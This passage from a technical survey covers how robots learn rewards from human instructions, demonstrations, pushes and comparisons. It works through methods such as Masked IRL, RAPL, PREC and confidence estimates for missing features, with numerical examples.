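A simpler method would set all irrelevant inputs to zero, much as FLEX removes a feature it identifies as unnecessary. This works if the mask is right, but if the mask wrongly excludes the laptop, the network can't learn how the reward depends on the laptop's position, no matter how many demonstrations it gets.

With a penalty, enough evidence can outweigh a wrong mask. Suppose the mask marks laptop distance as irrelevant instead of tilt. If the robot averages the penalty over all training states and λ is 10, the correct weights (2, 0) receive a penalty of 10, while (0, 2) receive none. Each time the owner picks a trip that is 0.5 further from the laptop but 0.5 less upright, the other part of the loss, which measures fit to her choices, grows by 1 less for the correct weights than for (0, 2). After 11 such choices, the correct weights have the lower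 total loss. The network also needs no mask after training, so a wrong mask for a new instruction cannot remove any of its inputs.

Hwang and colleagues tested this in simulation with 242 preferences built from five features: distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the orientation of the mug. The simulated person could like, dislike or ignore each feature. They trained each method on 40 preferences and measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two new trajectories. With perfect masks, both deletion and the penalty did better than the same network without masks. With GPT-4o's masks, deletion did poorly, especially as demonstrations increased, while the penalty still gave a stable improvement.

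This agrees with the argument for a penalty, but it doesn't show that a penalty lets the learner use a relevant input that the mask excludes. The paper suggests that deletion failed because it removed such inputs, but in its only measurement of mask quality, GPT-4o's masks for clear instructions included every relevant input, along with some unnecessary ones. That measurement covered only preferences about a single distance, so masks for tilt or for several features at once may have been worse.

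In the same simulation, Masked IRL reportedly needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than the network without masks to rank trajectories with similar accuracy. Deletion needed at most 33% more demonstrations than Masked IRL, so most of the saving seems to come from using any mask. Masked IRL did well with as few as five demonstrations per preference, but it trained on 40 preferences, or 200 demonstrations in total. This doesn't show how well it would do with only five demonstrations from a single owner.

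### Making vague instructions clearer

An owner may say only "Stay away" while she guides the arm around the laptop. Masked IRL then gives GPT-5 her words, her demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. GPT-5 has to find the instruction that best explains the difference between the two paths, here "Stay away from the laptop", and GPT-4o then produces the mask from that instruction. Like ALGAE, Masked IRL compares two trajectories to find out what she cares about. If her demonstration avoids two objects, GPT-5 can return an instruction for each.

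The researchers tested six simple preferences, with instructions that omitted either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). The clarified instructions included the correct one in 76.4% of cases. The table shows how this affected the masks. Precision is the share of inputs marked relevant that actually were, and recall is the share of relevant inputs that the mask included.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
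|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Vague, then clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 |
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 |

Clarification mostly removed unnecessary inputs. Recall fell slightly, although the difference could be due to chance. A vague instruction can lead to a broad mask that includes the laptop along with everything else, whereas wrongly guessing that the person meant the table leads to a narrow mask without the laptop.

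Clarified instructions still led to better rewards for new preferences, whether the method used a penalty, deletion or no mask. With clarification and the penalty together, accuracy was 21.4% higher than with neither. This figure is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate round, which a robot in a home would not be able to identify.

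### Results on a real arm

For the real robot, two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. Without further training, Masked IRL ranked trajectories for new preferences more accurately than the other methods. Its reward also changed less when the researchers added noise to irrelevant inputs, but the penalty trains the network to do almost exactly that.

The regret results are more informative. The researchers used each learned reward to choose the best trajectory from a recorded set, then measured how much worse this choice was than the truly best one. Regret was 44.8% lower with GPT-4o's masks and 59.4% lower with perfect masks than for the network without masks. However, choosing from recorded trajectories does not test whether a planner would exploit errors in the reward, as happened in Tien and colleagues' experiments.

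According to MIT AeroAstro, the project's arm also wiped a table while staying close to it and handed over a bag of chips while staying away from a person and a table. The researchers plan to add cameras, which will require a different kind of mask because a language model can judge whether "laptop position" matters but not whether a particular pixel does.

### Masks for camera images

Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, mask whole objects instead. Their method, LGA, has three steps:

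1. A vision system finds the objects in the image and describes them in words.
2. GPT-4 decides which kinds of object and which colours matter for the instruction.
3. The robot sets the pixels of all other objects to zero.

The robot then learns a policy that imitates the demonstrations using the masked images as input. It does not learn a reward, so it cannot score a trajectory or plan a new one to suit the owner's preferences. The policy does not receive the instruction, because the mask already contains the information the robot needs from the instruction. If the owner asks for a fruit, for example, only the fruit remains visible.

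In 13 simulated scenarios, LGA succeeded more often than ordinary copying with the same number of demonstrations. It did about as well with GPT-4's masks as with lists that 18 people wrote by hand, and using GPT-4 saved those people a lot of time. The four-legged robot Spot needed only one demonstration per task to learn to carry fruit to a person or throw away a drink, even with new target objects. Most failures happened because the vision system described an object badly. The simulated experiments avoided this problem by taking the objects and their names directly from the simulator.

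LGA deletes inputs, so it fails if the mask omits an object the task requires. In a more cautious version, the policy receives the original image as well as the masked one. The mask then directs the policy towards certain objects without hiding the rest, much like the penalty in Masked IRL. This version was also more robust than ordinary copying when colours changed or new objects appeared. *TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) also filters what a policy receives, using a learned transformation that suppresses irrelevant features.

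### When the mask hides something that matters

Leaving a relevant input out of a mask can do more harm than including an irrelevant one. If the mask includes the bowl unnecessarily, the robot may need more demonstrations to learn that the bowl doesn't matter, but if it leaves out the laptop, the robot may never learn to avoid the laptop. So when a language model is unsure whether an input matters, it is safer to include that input.

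A missing input can be hard to notice. If the robot deletes the laptop's position, but the laptop stands in the same place in every demonstration, the network can learn to avoid that part of the table from the hand's position alone. It will pass any test with the laptop there, and the error appears only when someone moves the laptop and the robot keeps avoiding the empty spot. If the laptop moves between demonstrations, the reward explains the owner's detours poorly, however many she gives. With a penalty instead of deletion, the network may respond too weakly to the laptop, so the robot passes too close to it.

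Instructions make this error likely because people rarely say everything they want. An owner who says "Stay away from the laptop" probably also wants the robot not to spill her coffee. Her demonstrations keep the mug upright, and deep IRL could learn this from them. But a mask based only on her words marks the hand's rotation as irrelevant, and the penalty then trains the network to ignore tilt.

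LGA has the same weakness. If a person says "Throw away the can" without adding that the robot should avoid electronics, the mask leaves out a laptop on the floor. Peng and colleagues use a preference-conditioned version, PLGA, to infer hidden preferences or ask about them. To find gaps in the mask, the robot searches for two demonstrations whose starting scenes look identical after masking but whose trajectories clearly differ. Once it has a preference that explains the difference, it makes a new mask that accounts for that preference.

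PLGA had higher average success than LGA in nine simulated tasks, but the improvement was statistically significant in only four. On a Spot robot, PLGA learned to avoid a laptop from demonstrations of avoiding a drill. Twelve people found it less tiring to describe a preference than to correct a list of relevant objects. Peng and colleagues suggest using the same approach for rewards, where it could check the masks in Masked IRL.

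The check depends on having the right demonstrations. If the drill is on the floor every time, the person always takes the same detour, and no pair of demonstrations reveals that the mask is missing something. Even when there is such a pair, PLGA uses only the fact that her behaviour changed, so it can learn that she avoids electronics but not how far from them she wants the robot to stay.

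## Adapting image encoders and sharing features between people

Masking objects simplifies a camera image, but the robot still has to work out features such as the distance between mug and laptop from the pixels. Most robots use an encoder pretrained on a large collection of pictures or videos. One common encoder was trained to name the objects in photographs, another to fill in hidden parts of an image, and a third to tell which frames of a video are close together in time. This training doesn't use anyone's preferences, so the encoder may treat two images as similar when the robot's owner considers them very different.

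Suppose the robot has three videos of itself carrying coffee. In video A, the mug passes over the laptop. In video B, filmed a minute later, the mug goes around it. Video C shows the same detour in the evening, with a red mug. A and B have nearly the same pixels, so an encoder trained on photographs may place them close together and C far away. The owner would pair B with C, because the mug avoids the laptop in both.

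### Spending the comparisons on the encoder

The usual way to learn a reward from images is joint learning from a person's comparisons. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, use the comparisons only to adjust the encoder. A fixed formula then computes the reward. They call the method representation-aligned preference-based learning, or RAPL, and first presented it in *What Matters to You?*

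A person ranks three videos from best to worst. The robot takes the best one as a reference and infers that the middle one resembles it more than the worst one does. If d(best, middle) is the distance between two videos according to the encoder, the probability of this judgement is

P = exp(−d(best, middle)) / (exp(−d(best, middle)) + exp(−d(best, worst)))

If the distances are 0.5 to the middle video and 0.3 to the worst, P is only 0.45. Training changes the encoder to raise P. If the distances become 0.2 and 1.2, P rises to 0.73. In most of the simulations, Tian and colleagues changed only the last layer of an encoder pretrained on photographs, which turns each image into 32 numbers.

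These rankings differ from SIRL's similarity queries because "alike" here means "similarly good". As with pretraining on one person's comparisons, the resulting encoder suits that person but may not capture a distinction that matters to her housemate.

### Matching two videos with optimal transport

The robot gets its reward by comparing its own video with one the person likes, using optimal transport to measure the difference. Each of the robot's frames is like a pile of sand, and each preferred frame is like a hole of the same size. The difference between the videos is the least total effort needed to fill every hole, where the effort of moving sand is the amount moved times the distance between the two frames' embeddings.

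In an invented example, each video has three frames and the encoder outputs a single number, closeness to the laptop. The table gives the distance between each pair of frames.

| Robot's frames | Preferred frame 1 (0.0) | Preferred frame 2 (0.2) | Preferred frame 3 (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 (0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Frame 2 (0.9) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Frame 3 (0.0) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

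The optimal plan sends frame 1 to preferred frame 3, frame 2 to preferred frame 2, and frame 3 to preferred frame 1. Each frame's pile holds a third of the sand, so the total cost is (0.0 + 0.7 + 0.0) / 3, or about 0.23. Matching the frames in order would give a total cost of 0.30. This one preferred video gives the robot a reward at every step. Each frame's reward is minus its share of the cost, so frames 1 and 3 get 0, and frame 2, where the mug is above the laptop, gets −0.23.

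In the example, a robot that never moved from its starting place, with the value 0.0 in all three frames, would have a cost of only 0.10 and rank above the robot that delivers the coffee over the laptop. The embedding must therefore also include progress towards the goal. The lowest-cost plan ignores the order of the frames, so reversing them would not change the cost. Tian and colleagues use an approximation that spreads each frame's sand over several holes, because the exact plan is slow to compute for long videos.

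### Tests with 20 and 150 rankings

In the main simulations, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal area, and the simulated person wanted it to push them together rather than one at a time. A harder version added distracting cubes. RAPL and a network that learned the reward directly from images each received 150 rankings, each of three videos. The table shows how well each learned reward followed the true one over the course of 100 videos, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. For the last column, the rewards were learned from rankings of videos of one make of arm and tested on another.

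| Source of the reward | Two objects | With distractors | Different arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Reward learned directly from images | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Encoder trained to fill in images, then adapted to the task's images | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Encoder trained to fill in images | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Encoder trained on photographs | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Encoder trained on the timing and descriptions of videos | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

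The last four rows use the same optimal-transport formula as RAPL, so the formula is of little use with an encoder that has learned nothing from the person. Further training on images of the task itself helped only slightly.

Policies trained with RAPL's reward succeeded about 70% of the time, while those trained with the other learned rewards succeeded about 10% of the time or less. With only 25 rankings, RAPL reached about 45%. The directly learned reward improved only a little with 300 rankings. Heat maps showed that the directly learned reward's network responded strongly to the arm and the background, while RAPL's responded to the objects and the goal. In a simpler two-dimensional world, the two rewards were similar in quality.

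RAPL had an advantage that the number of rankings doesn't reflect, because it matched the robot's videos to ten expert demonstrations, which a directly learned reward doesn't use. The demonstrations cannot explain the whole gap, since the pretrained encoders had them too and still failed. But no experiment gave the direct method the same information in another form.

Tian and colleagues tested RAPL on a real arm, starting from policies that copied 100 demonstrations of mixed quality. The person wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle, hold a bag of chips by the edge, and pick up a fork by the handle and place it gently in a bowl. RAPL learned from 20 real rankings per task, then produced 200 artificial rankings, which the researchers used to adjust the policy. The table gives the share of 15 trials in which the person approved of the robot's behaviour.

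| Task | Before | RAPL, 20 rankings | Direct reward, 20 rankings | Direct reward, 60 rankings | 100 rankings by hand, no learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Chips | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

RAPL was clearly better than the direct reward with the same 20 rankings, and on average it did as well as using 100 rankings made by hand. Its lead over the direct reward with 60 rankings was seven or eight trials out of 45, which could be due to chance. Needing fewer rankings saves useful time, since the researchers took about a day to collect 200 for one task.

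### What sharing saves

Even 20 rankings per task becomes a lot of work if every new person has to adjust an encoder for every task. The alternative is to learn the features once, from many people, and fit only the weights for each new person. SIRL's user study tried this on a small scale by learning features from nine people's answers and using them to fit a tenth person's reward.

Suppose T people each give n labels, and their rewards are different weighted sums of the same k features. All nT labels then help the robot learn the features, and a newcomer has to supply only enough labels for k weights. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, work out how much this saves when each feature is itself a weighted sum of d raw inputs. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the newcomer's expected error is at most

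σ² (dk / (nT) + k / m)

where m is the number of labels she gives and σ² is the amount of noise in the labels. If she taught the robot alone, the error would be about σ² d / m.

Suppose there are 97 inputs, 4 features, 50 earlier users with 1,000 labels each, and a new user with 40 labels. The error from estimating the features is 97 × 4 / 50,000, or about 0.008, and the error from estimating her weights is 4 / 40, or 0.1. She would need to give about 900 labels to reach the same total without the earlier users' data. This comparison is rough because it omits constants, but most of the remaining error comes from estimating her weights. Doubling the number of earlier users would reduce the total by only 0.004, while another 40 labels from her would nearly halve it.

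A distance is not a weighted sum of coordinates, so the coffee robot needs a more general version of the result. Du and colleagues prove one for nonlinear features, replacing dk with a measure of how complicated the features can be.

### Conditions for the saving

The result requires everyone's reward to be a weighted sum of the same k features, and people's weights to differ enough to reveal all of them. Suppose the features are laptop distance and tilt, and 50 people have weights of the same overall size. If 25 care only about laptop distance and 25 only about tilt, the robot can learn both features. If all 50 care about both equally, their labels reveal only the sum of the two, however many labels they give. The theorem requires the smallest squared singular value of the matrix of everyone's weights to be at least about T/k, which here is 50/2 = 25. The value is 25 for the evenly divided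 group, 0 for the uniform one, and 1 if 49 people care only about laptop distance and one only about tilt.

The theorem also requires n to be well above d, so each earlier user must give many more than 97 labels. With that many labels, the robot could have learned a fairly good reward from each of them separately. The saving therefore goes to newcomers, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a household where everyone answers 20 questions. The newcomer's scenes must also vary only in ways that the earlier users' scenes did. If the laptop never moved in the earlier users' scenes, the robot can't have learned from those scenes how distance to a laptop matters.

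The main bound holds on average over newcomers whose weights don't favour any one direction. The guarantee for a particular newcomer can be up to k times weaker. The labels are noisy numerical scores, not comparisons, although later work by Tripuraneni and colleagues covers other kinds of label under a different condition on diversity. The same group's *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (2020) reached a similar bound for linear features under stricter assumptions about the inputs. It also gives a lower limit on the number of labels any method needs to learn the shared features.

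### More people or more answers from each?

Language models face the same problem when their users disagree. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, a reward that treats them as one person leaves nearly half of them with the answer they like less. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give each user h a separate set of weights over shared features of the question x and answer y:

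r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

They learn the features together with the weights of everyone in the training group, then freeze the features. For a new user, they only have to learn the weights w_h, which is a convex problem, as in the early taxi-driver study. This combines joint learning for the training group with separate learning for new users.

Their theory concerns how well a model fitted to a sample of people predicts the choices of the whole population. With a fixed number of people, collecting more answers from each person eventually stops improving their bound on the error, because the sample may not be representative. For a fixed total of answers, the bound is lowest when as many people as possible give one answer each. Du and colleagues instead need many labels from each person, but they study a different question, since they assume that the group's weights cover every direction.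 In practice, one answer per person is too few for this model, because almost any features can explain a single answer if the weights can be chosen to fit it.

Barreto and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. The model had to learn the properties itself. With ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, it predicted about 70% of their other choices.

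They also fitted personal weights to features from a model trained without distinguishing between users. This did no better than giving everyone the same reward. If half the users like long answers and half dislike them, length has no effect on the average choice, so a network can predict that average without representing length. A robot's encoder could likewise omit features that people disagree about if it is trained on a household's pooled comparisons with no record of who made them. Large pretrained reward models such as Robometer also don't distinguish between users.

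Even the study's most realistic test used existing reward models, each trained on many people's choices, instead of individual people. With 50 comparisons from a reward model left out of training, the method matched or beat a single shared reward in most cases.

### One encoder and a few rewards

A company that sells exoskeletons may not want a separate reward for every customer. In the United States, powered leg exoskeletons for medical use need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, and a different policy for each wearer would multiply this work. PREC, the method in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), therefore learns a small, fixed number of rewards and assigns each person to one of them.

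1. The robot pools the trajectories of all users and trains an encoder to predict, from the current state and action, how the state will change in the next step. It ignores the users' labels at this stage.
2. It freezes the encoder and adds several small reward networks, called heads, one for each cluster of users.
3. It assigns each user to the head that best explains her labels, retrains the heads, and repeats both several times.
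4. It trains one policy for each head.

Users label short pieces of trajectory as good or bad. Suppose the owner has given three labels. One head gives her labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. The products are 0.504 and 0.12, so if both heads were equally likely beforehand, she belongs to the first with a probability of about 81%, and the robot assigns her to it. When the robot retrains the heads, her labels have a weight of 1 for the first and 0.05 for the other. The small weight helps prevent a head with few users from overfitting their labels.

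Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking or running bodies, with 30 artificial users who each gave 50 or 100 labels. Each user had different weights for the same three features, such as upright posture, steady direction and the right speed. With three or five heads and error-free labels, PREC satisfied users more, both on average and among the least satisfied 30%, than one shared reward, a separate reward for each user, or methods that learn a short description of each user. The advantage largely remained when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

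To measure what the pretrained encoder contributed, they replaced it with an ordinary network. Satisfaction ranges from 0 to 1, and the figures are averages over versions with two, three and five heads.

| Simulated body | All users, ordinary network | All users, pretrained encoder | Least satisfied 30%, ordinary network | Least satisfied 30%, pretrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.784 | 0.798 | 0.545 | 0.574 |
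| Ant | 0.417 | 0.468 | 0.141 | 0.165 |
| Hopper | 0.643 | 0.766 | 0.510 | 0.585 |
| Walker2d | 0.512 | 0.577 | 0.425 | 0.481 |

The pretrained encoder helped in every case, but by very different amounts. For Hopper, a one-legged body, PREC did much better than separate rewards with 10 to 50 labels per user, but separate rewards had the highest average satisfaction with 500. Sharing a reward therefore helps mainly when each person has given few labels.

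The choice of bodies suits the encoder because posture and speed affect how a body moves next, so representing them helps a network predict movement. But a laptop on a table stays where it is, so the encoder could predict the next change in the coffee robot's state perfectly without the laptop's position. Once frozen, the encoder might therefore leave that position out permanently. Kim and colleagues plan to extend the method to real people and physical robots.

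### A concern that nobody else shares

The owner who wants to protect her grandmother's wooden bowl may be the only one of 50 users with that concern. If the robot learns a limited number of features from everyone's labels, it is unlikely to learn one for bowls. She is like the one person out of 50 who cares about tilt in the sharing bound. Barreto and colleagues' simulated users all had opinions on the same 13 properties, and Kim and colleagues' on the same three features, so neither study tested a user with a concern that no one else shared.

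PREC's encoder never uses people's labels, so it does not depend on how many people share a concern, but its heads do depend on this. Suppose there are 30 users with 50 labels each, and the owner has her own head. Her 50 labels count fully, while the other 29 people's 1,450 labels count at 0.05 each, for a total of 72.5. The other users together therefore have more influence on her reward than she does. The satisfaction of the worst-off 30% would show this only faintly, because it averages over nine of the 30 people.

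Collecting more labels from her helps only if the features can represent what she wants, and they can't without a bowl feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes preference questions that direct a person's attention to features their earlier teaching left unclear, but it also assumes that someone has supplied a set of candidate features.

She can keep the shared features and add one of her own. It can be learned from her comparisons, as Katz and colleagues did for each driver, or taught with feature traces, as Bobu and colleagues proposed. Mehta and Losey argue that a robot should use the features it already knows when they fit, but not be limited to them. The other users' labels still save her work on laptop distance and tilt. But nobody else's labels help with the bowl, so she has to provide all the data for that feature herself, perhaps as ten traces that lead away from the bowl.

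## Fitting the weights and noticing a missing feature

Ten traces may give the robot a feature for the grandmother's bowl, but it still has to learn how much the bowl matters compared with the laptop, the tilt of the mug and the length of the path. With the features fixed, the robot has only a handful of weights to learn. It starts with a guess and updates it whenever the owner demonstrates the task, pushes the robot or chooses between options.

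### Weights from demonstrations

Under the noisily rational model with β = 1, the log-probability of a demonstration τ is

log p(τ | θ) = θ · Φ(τ) − log Σ exp(θ · Φ(τ′)), summed over all possible trajectories τ′

To make the demonstration more probable, the robot needs the slope of this expression with respect to each weight. The first term contributes Φ(τ), the feature totals of the demonstration. The slope of the second term is

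Σ exp(θ · Φ(τ′)) Φ(τ′) / Σ exp(θ · Φ(τ′))

This is an average of the feature totals of all trajectories, in which each trajectory counts in proportion to its probability. It gives the totals the robot would expect from a person with the current weights. For a set of demonstrations, the gradient and the update are therefore

gradient = average Φ in the demonstrations − expected Φ under the current weights

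new θ = θ + α × gradient

where α is the step size. In their 2022 paper on feature traces, Bobu and colleagues derive the same gradient but print a minus sign in the update. A minus would be right for a cost, which the robot tries to keep low. With a reward, it would make the demonstrations less probable at every step.

In this example, the owner can choose only the straight path or the detour from the earlier comparison. The straight path has a total laptop closeness of 2.0 and takes 4 steps, while the detour has 0.5 and takes 6. The robot's current weights are 0 for the laptop and −0.5 per step, so the predicted probability that she takes the detour is only 0.27. The expected totals are about 1.6 for laptop closeness and 4.5 for steps. She demonstrates the detour, and the gradient is about (−1.1, 1.5). After one update with α = 0.1, the weights are about −0.11 and −0.35, and the probability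 of the detour rises to 0.37.

Both weights have changed, and from this one demonstration the robot can't tell whether she wants to avoid the laptop or minds long paths less than it had assumed. More updates with the same demonstration would not settle this. The weights would also keep growing, because the expected totals never quite reach those of the detour. Designers therefore stop the updates early or penalize large weights.

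For an arm, Bobu and colleagues estimate the expected totals from sampled trajectories, as Finn, Levine and Abbeel did.

### Weights from a push

A push lasts only a moment, but the update needs the features of a whole trajectory. The robot therefore bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and treats the result as the path the owner wanted. It then makes a single update:

new θ = θ + α (Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned))

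The corrected path takes the place of the demonstration, and the robot's own plan takes the place of the expected behaviour. Abi Nader and colleagues describe where the step size comes from. The robot treats its current weights as the centre of a bell curve with variance α, and looks for the weights that make the push most probable without straying too far from that centre:

θ · (Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned)) − ‖θ − θ_old‖² / 2α

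Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the update. A large α means the robot is unsure of its current weights and will change them a lot after one push.

Suppose the robot has one feature for how low the mug stays over the table and one for how close it is to the laptop. Its weights are (1, 0), so it ignores the laptop. Its planned path has feature values (0.2, 0.9). The owner pushes the arm away from the laptop, which also lowers the mug slightly, and the corrected path has values (0.25, 0.4). The difference is (0.05, −0.5), and adding it to the weights with a step size of 2 gives (1.1, −1.0). The robot now plans a path that avoids the laptop. The 2022 paper prints a minus sign in this update too, which would give (0.9, 1.0) and send the mug towards the laptop.

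The owner didn't mean to lower the arm, but the weight for staying low rose anyway. FERL reduces such side effects by updating only the weight of the feature that changed most, because earlier research found that people find it easier to correct one feature at a time. The new weights would then be (1, −1.0). This works only if the features have similar ranges, and it ignores one of her corrections if she did want to change two things at once.

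### Weights from comparisons

When the owner chooses between two trajectories, the sum over all possible trajectories has only two terms, and the demonstration update becomes

new θ = θ + α (1 − P) (Φ(chosen) − Φ(rejected))

where P is the probability the robot had given to her choice. A choice it considered 88% likely moves the weights by only 0.12 of the difference in features, while one it considered 27% likely moves them by 0.73.

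The robot can also decide which two trajectories to show. *Robots That Know What to Ask* cites work by Sadigh and colleagues from 2017 on choosing comparisons that reduce uncertainty about the reward. One common way to choose is to calculate how much information the robot can expect from the answer:

expected information = H(average P) − average H(P)

P is the probability that she picks trajectory A under one candidate set of weights, and H is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer in bits. The averages are over all candidate sets of weights. The first term is high if the robot can't predict her answer. The second is high if she would answer almost at random whatever her weights are.

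Suppose the robot thinks the weights for laptop distance and uprightness are equally likely to be (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2). The table shows how much information the robot can expect to gain from each of three possible questions.

| Difference between A and B | P under (2, 0) | P under (1, 1) | P under (0, 2) | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 bits |
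| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.11 bits |
| (1, −1) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.32 bits |

The robot should ask the last question. It separates the same candidates as the second, but its trajectories differ more, so her answer is less likely to be a mistake. For the same reason, the formula rules out Bıyık and colleagues' question about merging at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The passenger's answer would be hard to predict, but it would be nearly random whichever candidate was correct.

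All the candidates use only the features the robot already has. Without a bowl feature, none of them gives the bowl any weight, so the robot has no reason to choose a question that would reveal that the owner cares about it.

### When no weights explain the input

Suppose the robot's only feature is the height of the mug above the table, and a person keeps turning the arm to hold the mug upright. Each push also moves the arm slightly up or down, so the robot adjusts the weight for height. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) shows an example in which the robot learns meaningless weights this way and its path starts to oscillate. Keeping track of uncertainty about the weights does not prevent this, because the robot still assumes that one of its candidate weights is right.

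Bobu and colleagues first presented their solution in 2018. It uses the number β from the noisily rational model, which designers usually fix in advance as a measure of how reliable people are. Their robot instead estimates β from each input and interprets it as confidence that its features can explain what the person did. If the person's behaviour looks close to optimal under some set of weights, β is high. If it looks random under every set, β is low and the robot may lack a feature.

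For demonstrations, the robot tries out many combinations of weights and β and calculates the probability of each. All the sets of weights must have the same length, because doubling the weights and halving β would leave the predictions unchanged. This calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm, so for pushes the researchers use a shortcut:

confidence = constant / (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)

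The vector u is the person's push, and its squared length measures her effort. The vector u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount.

If she presses the arm straight down to lower the mug, her push is close to the smallest one that would have had the same effect. If her push takes an effort of 4 and the smallest takes 3.8, the confidence is 1 / (4 − 3.8) = 5, leaving out the constant. If she instead turns the mug upright with the same effort and the arm sinks slightly, a light press with an effort of 0.5 would have lowered it just as far. The confidence is then only 1 / (4 − 0.5), or about 0.29, because most of her effort went into something that the robot's features don't measure.

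In FERL, a confidence below a set threshold makes the robot ask for feature traces. The new feature starts with a weight of 0, and the robot then updates that weight using the push it could not explain before. The 2020 method has no way to add a feature, so it limits the damage by shrinking the update:

new θ = θ + α p (Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned))

p is the probability that the robot's features can explain the push. The paper writes the update with a minus sign because it uses costs. The robot calculates p by comparing its confidence with confidence values from earlier pushes for which the researchers knew whether the relevant feature was missing. If p were 0.2 in the laptop example, the weights would change only from (1, 0) to (1.02, −0.2).

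### Tests of the confidence estimate

Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its confidence was low for every set of weights. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered it further.

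The method sometimes failed when people started from a different position. Some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that people were trying to avoid the laptop. The other paths passed close to the laptop, and the robot's confidence was rightly low for those. A missing feature can therefore go unnoticed when it changes together with a known one.

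Another 12 people each pushed the robot to correct the cup's height, its angle or its distance from a person. The researchers calculated the confidence for each push twice, once with the relevant feature in the robot's set and once without it. Confidence was significantly higher with the feature (p = 0.0017), although it was also low for some pushes about known features.

In the final study, 12 people corrected a robot that either used the confidence estimate or learned fully from every push. The two versions did equally well when the robot had the relevant feature, but when it lacked the feature, the version with the estimate ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour (p = 0.001). In a survey, participants noticed fewer unwanted changes with the estimate, but they did not rate the robot significantly higher for completing the task or understanding them. The lack of a clear improvement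 in these ratings makes sense, because a robot that disregards a push about the cup's angle still carries the cup at the wrong angle.

### Clumsy input or a missing feature?

A clumsy push can produce the same low confidence as a missing feature. If the owner wants the mug lower but shoves the arm mostly sideways, a much smaller push would have lowered it just as far. A robot using FERL might then ask her for ten traces to teach a feature it already has. A robot using the 2020 method would mostly ignore a push it should have learned from.

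The estimate also depends on how hard she pushes. If she pushes twice as hard in the same direction and the features change in proportion, both efforts quadruple, from 4 and 3.8 to 16 and 15.2. The confidence then falls from 5 to 1.25, although her aim is just as good.

To allow for some clumsiness, Bobu and colleagues compare the confidence with values from real people's pushes rather than with an ideal. They also calculate it separately for each feature, because people often change several by accident. But a single input may still not be enough to tell clumsiness from a missing feature.

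More input can help a robot distinguish imperfect demonstrations from a missing feature. In one test, the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's feature added up the distance to the table at every point of the path, so the best path lowered the cup to the table at once and kept it there. Most people lowered the cup gradually because this felt more natural. Each demonstration alone was poor by the robot's measure, but all 12 together led to the right weights with reasonably high confidence. When the body feature was missing, combining demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence instead. A robot that waits for several corrections before asking for a new feature should therefore make fewer unnecessary requests, but it will misbehave for longer.

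The robot can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss evidence of a missing feature as slight human clumsiness. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often with richer sets of features, since some combination of weights will fit almost any single input. A deep IRL network that uses all 97 numbers of the coffee scene could fit nearly every push, so the robot's confidence would rarely drop low enough to reveal a missing feature.

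### Features with uncertain weights

The robot can be highly confident in weights that are wrong. Suppose it has all the features it needs, and the owner gives ten demonstrations in which she concentrates on holding the mug upright. The mug's distance from the laptop varies between demonstrations. Standard IRL will give that distance a small weight, although she may care about it and have been too focused on keeping the mug upright to control it.

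*Robots That Know What to Ask* describes this problem by giving each feature its own β:

p(τ) ∝ exp(Σ β_i θ_i Φ_i(τ)), summed over all features i

The number β_i measures how much attention the person paid to feature i. Only the product of β_i and θ_i affects the demonstrations, so they look the same whether she gave the laptop no attention (β_i = 0) or doesn't care about it (θ_i = 0). The paper's method, called ASQ, has the robot ask her in five steps:

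1. The robot calculates how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. It compares this variance with simulated demonstrations in which the person either attended to the feature or ignored it.
3. It finds the set of neglected features that best explains all the variances.
4. It names these features, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.
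5. It fits the weights to the old and new demonstrations together.

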